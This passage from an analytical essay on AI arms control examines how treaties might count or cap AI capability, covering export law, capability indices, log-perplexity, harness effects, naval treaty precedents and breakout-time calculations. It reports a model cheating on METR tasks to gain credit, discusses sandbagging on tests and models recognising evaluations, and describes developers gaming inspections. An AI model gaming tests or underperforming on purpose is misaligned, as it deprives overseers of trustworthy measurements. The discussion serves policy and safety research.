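AI knowledge is also easier to preserve. Someone with a drawing of a bomb still needs a machinist to shape the parts, but any suitable chips can run a training program as written. Researchers have published many of the main methods, along with working code. Companies keep the rest in their own files, which are as easy to copy as the weights.

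A partial ban would also preserve related skills. People in the nuclear power industry learn some of what a bomb designer needs to know, but engineers doing permitted AI work would learn far more of what frontier training requires, because training small models and running large ones involve most of the same methods. The only skills they would not practise are those specific to very large training runs.

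Imitators have also followed more quickly in AI than they did in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain seven years after, while developers of open AI models trail the leading companies by four to eight months. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the nuclear programs also had to produce plutonium, and today's followers can query their rivals' models and hire their staff. Even so, it is hard to see how others could catch up so fast if only a few people at the leading companies had the essential knowledge.

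AI systems themselves may matter most for preserving know-how. Models learn from code and research papers and can explain them, write new code and help find faults. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a future model as an on-demand technical consultant that could improve a design over many rounds of questions. A stored model keeps what it has learned, so if a treaty leaves capable models in use, or if people have already downloaded them, a new team could learn from them after the last experienced engineers have left.

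It is unclear how much of the tacit skill these systems have. The agents in METR's experiment levelled off much sooner than human researchers, so some of the skill presumably remains with people. But the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has been growing, so the case for uninvention weakens the longer a freeze takes to arrange.

After a long pause, developers would probably have some failed runs and spend some months relearning lost know-how. That delay would be useful to an inspector, but nobody could measure it in advance or write it into a treaty.

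### How export law treats information

Governments already try to control information that leaves no trace at a border. Export law covers "technology" as well as goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty governments coordinate their export controls, defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of plans, formulas, models or help from an expert.

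Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that export controls on technology cover information only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. Basic learning algorithms usually fail this test because they have so many uses. A model trained on carefully labelled military data is more likely to pass. Governments interpret such terms differently. They may also control unlisted software and technology destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program.

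Export controls generally exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research. There is little point in requiring a licence for something everyone can already get. But a company can therefore remove a model from the controls by publishing it. An American rule issued in January 2025 and later abandoned would have extended controls to model weights.

American export law also applies when people share technical knowledge. If an engineer explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a "deemed export". Companies and universities manage the risk with screening, access restrictions and logs. This is the closest existing practice to a control on know-how, but it applies only to new transfers and cannot remove knowledge people already have.

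Enforcement is weak even for these transfers. Brockmann notes that authorities can see very little of them and have to rely on special audits and digital forensics. Some researchers don't realise they are exporters.

A model can also supply controlled information without anyone exporting its weights. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, asked models from four leading American developers simple questions about weapons technology. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, though nobody tested the answers by building anything. Just Security argues that the developer is probably the exporter in such cases, even though it may not know who asked or where they were.

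Export control can still be worthwhile if the aim is delay. AI Frontiers describes it as giving the controlling country time before competitors catch up. Disarmament would require more information than export licensing does, because a treaty inspector would need to know about every copy that already exists, not just the next transfer.

### Weights and know-how against the five tests

Inspectors could tell one model from another if the parties agreed on a rule for versions and opened their training records, but they could not tell one copy of a model from another. Know-how does not come in discrete units. Inspectors could at best count the people who have it, and a government that listed its best AI researchers would show its rivals whom to recruit.

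Observing the weights is nearly as hard. Outsiders can see that a company offers a model but not where it keeps the files, and the company would regard close inspection of the weights as a threat to its most valuable secret.

Weights do best on the third test, whether the count follows capability. For a given amount of inference, the weights determine what a system can do, so a party that lost every copy of its best weights would immediately lose capability. But the number of models is a poor measure of capability, because one excellent model is worth more than ten mediocre ones.

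Weights and know-how both fail the fourth test, whether an item stays gone, so neither can serve as a unit for a reduction. Deleting a model eliminates it only if no other copy exists, and nobody can establish that for a model that has ever been outside continuous custody. Published models are known to have other copies.

Rebuilding takes anywhere from minutes to several months. A party with a hidden copy of the weights needs only the chips to run it. A party without a copy has to train again, and the number of chips it was allowed to keep mostly determines how long that takes and whether anyone notices.

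## Scoring capability directly

Chips, computation, running systems and stored weights are all imperfect measures of what AI can do. A treaty might therefore limit capability itself, since several organisations already test models and give them numerical scores. Two governments could agree that no model may score above a certain number. Halving that number, as they would halve a stock of warheads, makes sense only on certain kinds of scale.

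### What "half as capable" would have to mean

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order. A race's runner-up may finish a second behind the winner or an hour behind. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. A room that warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius changes as much as one that warms from 20 to 30, but it does not become twice as warm, since the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68 degrees. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a zero that means none of the quantity, so half of 10 kilograms is half as heavy in any unit.

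A treaty to halve capability needs a ratio scale. A treaty that lowers the limit by ten points every year needs an interval scale, or the parties cannot tell whether one year's step is as large as the next. A fixed ceiling needs only an ordinal scale, because the parties have to agree only on which models are above it.

Test scores also cannot be added together the way warheads can. Two models that each score 150 do not amount to one that scores 300, so a country has no total score to reduce. A limit would have to apply to each model separately, and it would not restrict how many copies of a model the owner ran.

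### An index with an arbitrary zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for their capability scores. They assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of test b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α_b is 1, models one, two and three points more capable score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Equal gains in capability bring smaller and smaller gains in score near the top, so halving a model's score doesn't halve its capability.

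A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the published results. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

Different sets of numbers fit the results equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore picked one test, a common-sense reading exercise called WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so GPT-4 looks 60 percent as capable as GPT-5. If 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, it would look 92 percent as capable. The published index uses another scaling,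 on which GPT-5 scores 150.

Comparisons between differences do not depend on the choice of zero and unit. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 whichever zero and unit the researchers choose. The index is therefore an interval scale, if one number can describe a model's ability and the S-shaped curve is right. On such a scale, lowering a ceiling by a set number of points is more meaningful than halving it. Negotiators could, for example, lower it by 0.55 points, which is a year of progress at the frontier (the 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 0.67).

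A ceiling on the index would still be hard to administer. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 points of one another, or a few months of progress, so small errors could determine which of them the ceiling allowed. Every model's score can also change when the researchers refit the formula with new results. A treaty could prevent this by freezing one version of the index, but models would soon get nearly everything right on the frozen tests. Few models do well on newer tests yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those tests are.

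### Measuring capability in hours

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, looks more promising because hours have a true zero. Half of an eight-hour horizon is therefore four hours, and this doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. METR estimates the horizon by timing skilled people on a collection of tasks and fitting a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer.

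The hours measure the length of tasks, though, and it is unclear whether a model that can handle tasks twice as long is twice as capable. Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts their capability score into a time horizon fairly accurately:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), in minutes.

GPT-5's estimated time horizon is about three hours, and GPT-4's is a little under four minutes. Halving GPT-5's horizon would lower its capability score by only 0.19 points, to about the level of o4-mini, which OpenAI released four months earlier. Halving its capability score would put it below Claude 2.0, from 2023. Either result could be called "half of GPT-5", although o4-mini and Claude 2.0 were released about two years apart.

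Cheating can also make time horizons hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model found ways to get credit on some tasks without doing the work as intended. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

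The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four halvings. A government could therefore meet four successive targets for halving its model's time horizon by changing only the scoring rule. A treaty could fix the rule in advance. Counting every cheated task as a failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but it may understate danger, since a model that outwits its testers has shown an ability that might well worry a rival government.

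### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it. Measuring log-perplexity does not involve setting tasks.

To calculate this average prediction error, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the logarithm and changes the sign. The average over n tokens is

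log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(next token),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero, so lower is better.

Pachocki supports the measure because he thinks pretraining, the main phase of training, gives a model latent abilities that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out. If he is right, the quality of the base model largely determines what those methods can produce. OpenAI has tracked this quality for years by testing each base model on text kept out of its training data. The company currently uses a fixed snapshot of its own code for this test, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

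The table gives the published values. The middle column converts them into the probability the model typically gave the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
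| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The mathematics made the strongest impression on Pachocki. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and when it switched to the model at 0.76, important results began to come one after another. He thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring and alignment is unlikely to keep up. He also expects that as models approach the 0.68 to 0.70 window, they will recognise tests more often and the main current methods of auditing their alignment will work less well.

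He asks the other developers for shared norms, including transparency standards, for evaluating such models and for challenging each model's safety case by the time anyone first uses it. He also asks them to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the present monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

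Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation, not the ceiling OpenAI's chief scientist wants the industry to adopt. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters, as cited by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), reported that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

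A limit on log-perplexity would have an advantage over one on training compute. The blogger thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers a log-perplexity limit because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A FLOP limit would have to fall every year to keep pace with better methods, but a log-perplexity limit of 0.76 could stay at 0.76 because the score reflects better pretraining methods. A developer can also measure log-perplexity during a run and stop before the model crosses the limit.

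### Objections to log-perplexity

Critics first pointed to tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Raschka explains that models with different tokenisers have different things to predict, so their scores generally can't be compared. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one model's tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is roughly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change.

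Dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens solves this problem. Both models in the example then score 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when he published a result for the company's MAI-2 Base. The model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes another measure that corrects for tokenisers.

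The choice of test data is harder to settle, because a model can predict news articles well and computer code badly. Pachocki acknowledges that developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, and that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. He replies that developers who want to be transparent can find ways to compare base models. Suleyman agrees that a shared standard needs different test data, since Microsoft had OpenAI's test data only by special permission. Negotiators of a treaty between the United States and China would have to agree on how much of the test text should be English, Chinese or code, and each choice would favour some developers' models.

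The most damaging objection to log-perplexity is that it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5, whose time horizon is nearly fifty times GPT-4's by the formula above. If governments had set a minimum log-perplexity just below GPT-4's in 2023, almost none of that progress would have broken the rule. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. He proposes using the measure together with others, which is sensible, but the treaty would then depend heavily on those other measures.

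The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different worry, that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Precision matters here because the window in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities is only 0.02 wide.

He acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. thezvi adds that log-perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together partly because everything about AI keeps improving. Negotiators choosing a ceiling would therefore be guessing which abilities it would prevent.

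Log-perplexity has a zero, but it does not give a usable ratio scale, because no model can reach zero and nobody knows how much of the error on OpenAI's test data is unavoidable. If the unavoidable error is 0.3, going from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.6, the same drop removed nearly three-fifths. Equal drops also need not mean equal gains in ability, since Pachocki expects small improvements near this minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

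### Limits that are meant to rise

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on it in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding. They also want a series of capability thresholds, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. The criteria for the first threshold, they say, should focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

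Altman and Brockman favour basing these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and call it "our closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison also suggests a limitation, because IQ is not a ratio scale. Psychologists set the average at 100 by convention, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

Their limits would also rise over time, unlike those in an arms reduction. Altman wrote on X that the limits can increase as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists some of the missing details, including where the first limit lies, who would verify compliance, what happens after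 a breach and what governments would do. Dario Amodei, who had published his own principles for a law a few hours earlier, welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

### One model, two scores on the same day

Tests of finished models cover what log-perplexity leaves out, but the results depend on how the tester runs them. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a score as the result of four things: the model, its settings (including how long it may think), the harness (the program that presents the tasks and gives the model tools and memory) and the scoring. Scoring can matter as much as the settings or the harness. If a model succeeds on 80 percent of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times. Testers report both kinds of result.

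GPT-6 Astra is an extreme example of how much a score can depend on the harness. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The same weights scored 99.9 percent with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

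If a treaty had banned models that score above 80 percent on this test, Astra's legality would have depended on the harness. The standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, and the foundation treats it that way. But governments that want to prevent an ability from emerging anywhere need to know the best score anyone can get. A user can raise that score after the inspection by building a better harness, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

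### Underperforming on purpose

Developers now want high scores because high scores attract customers and investors. A capability ceiling would give any developer near it a reason to want low scores instead. The developer could give inspectors a poor harness, too little time to run the model, or a version trained to fail certain tasks. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

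A model might also hold back without its developer's knowledge. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this behaviour, called sandbagging, as an area of research. The company thought it could pose a risk of severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for routine tracking. A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one, so sandbagging becomes more relevant to a treaty if models grow more aware of being tested, as Pachocki expects.

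Log-perplexity is somewhat less exposed to these tricks, since the model is only predicting text, but a developer can still manipulate it. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that the measure mixes two things, how often a model is right and how confident it is. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer a probability c. Its log-perplexity is

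−a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c).

A model that is right 90 percent of the time and 90 percent confident scores 0.33. A model that is right 92 percent of the time but 99 percent confident scores a worse 0.38, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. A developer could exploit the measure by lowering the first model's confidence to 70 percent, which would worsen its score to 0.44 without changing any of its answers.

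Veličković and colleagues also prove that, for a wide class of models, if a model confidently copies one very long string of bits, there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost as good a log-perplexity. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B with a row of zeros and the same row ending in a one. As the rows grew longer, the model became almost certain to copy the row ending in a one wrongly, while the difference in log-perplexity shrank because one mistake among thousands of tokens hardly affects the average. This matters more to a user who needs a particular answer than for roughly ranking models under a treaty, but it is a reason not to treat a low log-perplexity as proof of any specific ability.

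Inspectors could undo the simplest manipulation by adjusting a model's confidence themselves before scoring it. They can also give the model extra training on the tested skill to see whether its performance jumps, compare its test results with the work it does for customers, and ask why a model scores much worse than expected for its training compute. Most of these checks require access to the weights or to internal records. None of them can prove that a model has no hidden ability, because even a determined search can miss one.

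### The cruiser yardstick

Naval negotiators also hoped to settle a dispute over unlike weapons with a single formula. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships. For cruisers, it set a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship but did not limit the number of ships. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on such a limit. The United States wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns that could cross the Pacific, whereas Britain wanted many smaller ones to protect its trade routes, and neither would count a ton of large cruiser as equal to a ton of small cruiser.

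In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson suggested calculating a ship's equivalent tonnage from its displacement, age and guns, a method newspapers and diplomats called the yardstick. A simple version might have multiplied each ship's tonnage by a factor for age and a factor for guns. Suppose a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns counts in full, and a 7,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns has an age factor of 0.75 and a gun factor of 0.8. The smaller ship counts as 4,200 tons. With a gun factor of 0.6 it counts as 3,150, and for a fleet of twenty such ships the difference equals about two of the larger cruisers. No measurement could show which factor was right, because ships of different kinds do different jobs. Every change in a factor favored one navy over another, and the governments never agreed on a formula.

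The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers into two classes by gun size and gave each navy a separate limit for each class.

| | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Tonnage of those cruisers | Tonnage of cruisers with smaller guns | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

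Age mattered only in the replacement rules, which let a navy replace a cruiser after 16 or 20 years, depending on when the ship was laid down. One clause kept the yardstick, letting the United States give up any of its last three large cruisers and build 15,166 tons of smaller ones in place of each. If it had traded all three, its total would have been 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's. The negotiators evidently set this rate to make the totals match, not by calculating what the ships could do in battle.

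The classes were cruder than a formula, but inspectors could have told them apart with a tape measure. They also gave designers a reason to build right up to the limit. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and counted in the lower class. After the treaty lapsed, Japan replaced those guns with 8-inch ones on the same hulls. A developer would be doing something similar if it kept a model just above a log-perplexity limit and then improved it through later training.

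### Scores as ceilings

Capability scores cannot be divided among countries and reduced step by step, but they can be used to set a ceiling, which only has to separate permitted models from forbidden ones. The London treaty suggests using several ceilings without combining them. A model could be in breach if its log-perplexity fell below an agreed value, or if it passed any of a few tests of dangerous skills in the best set-up that inspectors could devise. Because every score has a margin of error, the parties would have to set the legal limit some way below the level of capability they feared, and developers would complain that models between the two levels were banned.

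Lowering such a ceiling does not lower the scores of existing models. A developer could train an ability out of a model but could also train it back in, so the reliable way to comply is to withdraw every model above the new limit. The treaty then depends again on deleting those models' weights and all copies of them.

Scores do best on the third of the five tests for a unit of account, which is whether the number follows capability. They track capability more closely than any count of chips or operations, although each score measures only part of what a model can do. On the first test, inspectors can score every model if the treaty fixes the texts, tasks, harness and scoring rules, but they still have no separate items to count.

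Testing a model exposes fewer secrets than inspecting its weights would. Inspectors could bring sealed test material to the owner's data centre and leave with only the results. But even the results are sensitive. OpenAI hesitated before publishing its log-perplexity because competitors could learn from the figures where it stands, and thezvi notes that securities law may keep Anthropic, which has recently gone public, from releasing comparable figures before mid-December 2026. A larger problem is that inspectors can test only the models they know about, so a government that kept its best model secret would present its second-best one.

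Scores fail the fourth test because a country that withdraws a model keeps the means to bring it back. They don't help with the fifth test either. A party that broke the ceiling could move as fast as its stored weights and chips allowed, and the others would see a higher score only after finding and testing the new model.

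## Building a step-by-step reduction from several counts

None of the five candidate counts passes every test, but they fail different ones, so a treaty could use one count to make up for another's weaknesses. A ceiling on training restricts what owners may do with the chips they keep, and tests of finished models can show that better methods have made the ceiling too high. No combination of counts deals with copied weights or know-how, but a rival with few chips would still need time to train anything new, and several limits together can lengthen that time.

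### How long a defector would need

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the limits would need to regain the capability it gave up. Nuclear negotiators use the same idea. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges, enriched uranium stock and enrichment level. According to the Obama administration, these limits together raised the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed uranium, and governments calculated the breakout time from the results.

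For AI, the corresponding calculation gives the effective compute that a defector could gather before the others respond:

C_eff = N × H × U × W × A.

N is the number of chips, H is their peak speed and U is their utilisation, as before. W is the warning time in seconds, from the first forbidden operation until the other parties' response stops the work. A is the factor for better methods, set to 1 in the year the treaty begins.

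Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. If the others need 60 days to stop it, it can perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is half the minimum of 4 × 10²⁶ that Fithian's figures imply for GPT-6 Astra. If methods have meanwhile become three times as efficient, the same chips deliver the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, which is more than enough.

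Rearranging the formula gives the breakout time itself:

breakout time = C_target / (N × H × U × A),

where C_target is the training compute behind the forbidden capability, measured with the methods of the starting year. In the example it is 116 days without better methods and 39 days with them. The limits work if the breakout time is longer than the warning time.

A defector can break out openly or in secret. An open defector expels the inspectors and uses every chip it has, so N is large, but the others know at once, and W is mostly the time they take to decide what to do. A secret defector can use only chips that nobody else knows about, so N is small, but W may last years.

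### Is breakout time the right thing to reduce?

Negotiators who aimed for a longer breakout time would not have to agree on what "half as capable" means, because time has a true zero and a month is the same length for both sides. They could also compare unlike concessions, since the effects of scrapping half the chips and of doubling the efficiency penalty for training on inference-only chips can both be measured in extra days. They would also know when to stop cutting, because further cuts add little security once breakout takes comfortably longer than the others need to respond.

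But breakout time depends on the chosen target. The country with 100,000 chips needs 116 days for a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and three days for one of 10²⁵, so the parties must first agree on which capability they fear. They must also agree on A, for which published estimates differ greatly. The formula also covers only training, and a party that has kept a copy of a banned model can load it in minutes. Breakout time is therefore a better guide to how quickly a party could surpass existing models than to how quickly it could restore an old one.

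A long breakout time is useful only if somebody acts on the warning it provides, and it does not remove the temptation to rebuild first. If both countries have cut deeply, the one that rebuilds first gains a temporary monopoly, and each may rearm because it suspects the other of doing so.

Finally, inspectors cannot measure a breakout time. Two intelligence agencies would calculate different values from the same inventory, and if a treaty required "at least 120 days", any new research paper could put a country in violation by shortening the estimate. Breakout time is better used as a planning figure, which is how the IAEA uses its conversion times. Negotiators could use it to choose the limits, then write those limits in chips and FLOP.

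### The most detailed draft

The fullest design for such a package is the MIRI draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It combines a chip register with the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the approval requirement for runs above 10²² FLOP, and the research restrictions. The ban's threshold was already below the frontier when the draft was published, since DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

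The counting rules are more careful than those in current law. A developer would count operations both as performed and as 16-bit equivalents, then use the higher total, so switching to shorter numbers would not reduce the count. Models older than the treaty get a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of those had published weights. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people from using these models but possible to prevent large modifications. The 10²³ limit applies to each run, so the authority that approves runs would have to watch for repeated small additions.

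No unmonitored cluster could exceed 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second. The limit covers memory as well as arithmetic, because an arithmetic limit alone would allow 106 H20s. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 are enough to exceed the memory limit. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

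Everything larger would have to move into declared facilities within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available, update it every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. A broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction. The United States and China would manage the agreement together, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it started.

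The draft does not require anyone to give up working chips. If a country with a million H100-equivalents in monitored halls expelled the inspectors, then at 40 percent utilisation it would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 42 minutes and complete a run the size of Astra's in 12 days.

Scher and colleagues know about this weakness. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the chips and the factories that make them. They left the chips in place to balance effectiveness against political cost, since the same chips run existing models that they consider safe and that people want to keep using. The hardwired pause would try to avoid that tradeoff by replacing the chips, while MIRI's draft relies on inspection and enforcement. Gathering chips into a few facilities makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable, which Scher and colleagues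 expect to deter violators.

Their optimism depends heavily on fast enforcement. The draft's enforcement begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which rarely change a government's behaviour within 12 days. In an open breakout by a large owner, only physically stopping the machines would be fast enough, and the violator would have nuclear weapons.

Governments would adopt the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and taking more demanding steps as political support grew. The stages add obligations but don't remove chips, so even the last one is not a reduction in the sense of New START. Delay would weaken the draft. Scher and colleagues say that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, governments must control inference too, which would be more intrusive.

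### An invented schedule in three rounds

A hypothetical schedule, which no government has proposed, shows what actual cuts would add. One country declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and reduces them to 500,000, then 250,000, then 100,000. Its rivals cannot rule out that it has up to 50,000 more that it never declared. That figure is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a determined state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 at a single site. The last two columns give the time for a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

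| | Declared stock | Possible undeclared stock, as a share of declared | Breakout time, declared chips only | Breakout time with undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 5% | 12 days | 11 days |
| After round one | 500,000 | 10% | 23 days | 21 days |
| After round two | 250,000 | 20% | 46 days | 39 days |
| After round three | 100,000 | 50% | 116 days | 77 days |

The cuts lengthen the breakout time roughly sevenfold, even if the country has cheated as much as it can. But the uncertainty also grows. The undeclared chips change the breakout time by half a day at the start and by more than five weeks after the third round. To keep the uncertainty at 5 percent throughout, inspectors would have to reduce the possible undeclared stock to 25,000 chips, then 12,500, then 5,000.

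Each of those targets is harder than the one before. Satellites should detect a single site with 50,000 H100-equivalents unless the owner conceals it well, but one with 5,000 is too small for the open-source classifier to find. Serial numbers would help, since inspectors could strike each destroyed chip off the manufacturers' production records and treat whatever remained as possibly hidden. But some chips broke or went missing before anyone kept track of them. If that had happened to one in a hundred of the original million, 10,000 would stay on the list forever.

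Undeclared chips matter more when the treaty restricts what declared chips may do. If two countries each have 100,000 chips and can train freely, a secret extra 50,000 gives one of them 50 percent more computation. On the earlier estimates of two and a half to three months per doubling, that is worth less than two months of progress. If the treaty forbids frontier training on the declared chips and inspectors enforce the rule, the hidden 50,000 are the only chips doing frontier training. They could complete a run the size of Astra's in 232 days, however many chips are declared. Scher and colleagues likewise write that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

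The parties could start each round of cuts when the count is good enough, rather than on a set date. The second round, say, would begin only when each side accepted that the other had hidden no more than 25,000 chips. The parties would then have to focus on searching before they made the cuts that most depend on it. But either side could easily stall, because nobody can prove such an upper bound and a reluctant government could always say that it was not yet convinced.

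### The same schedule with better methods

Now suppose that the rounds are a year apart and that methods keep improving. The next table shows the recalculated breakout time, with the undeclared chips included, for the range of rates discussed earlier.

| | No progress | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| After round one | 21 days | 14 days | 7 days | 3.5 days |
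| After round two | 39 days | 17 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| After round three | 77 days | 23 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| Undeclared chips alone, after round three | 232 days | 69 days | 9 days | 1 day |

The smallest figures are not realistic forecasts, because a developer could not plan, start and debug a frontier run in nine hours. They mean that other delays, rather than chips, would be the main obstacle. The cuts lengthen the breakout time only if methods improve by less than a factor of about 1.9 a year. If methods improve faster, the country ends the three years closer to breakout than it began, even though it has only a tenth of its declared chips left.

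Deeper cuts in declared chips could not solve this at the higher rates of progress. With threefold annual progress, keeping the breakout time at 77 days after three years would require limiting the total to about 5,600 chips, and the undeclared stock alone could be nine times that.

Such deep cuts might slow the research, though AI systems running on the remaining chips might speed it up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The finding covers progress from all causes, including more computation, so it does not translate directly into A. It is still a reason to combine chip cuts with limits on research, as MIRI's draft does, or on what the remaining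 chips may be used for.

### Two countries with unequal stocks

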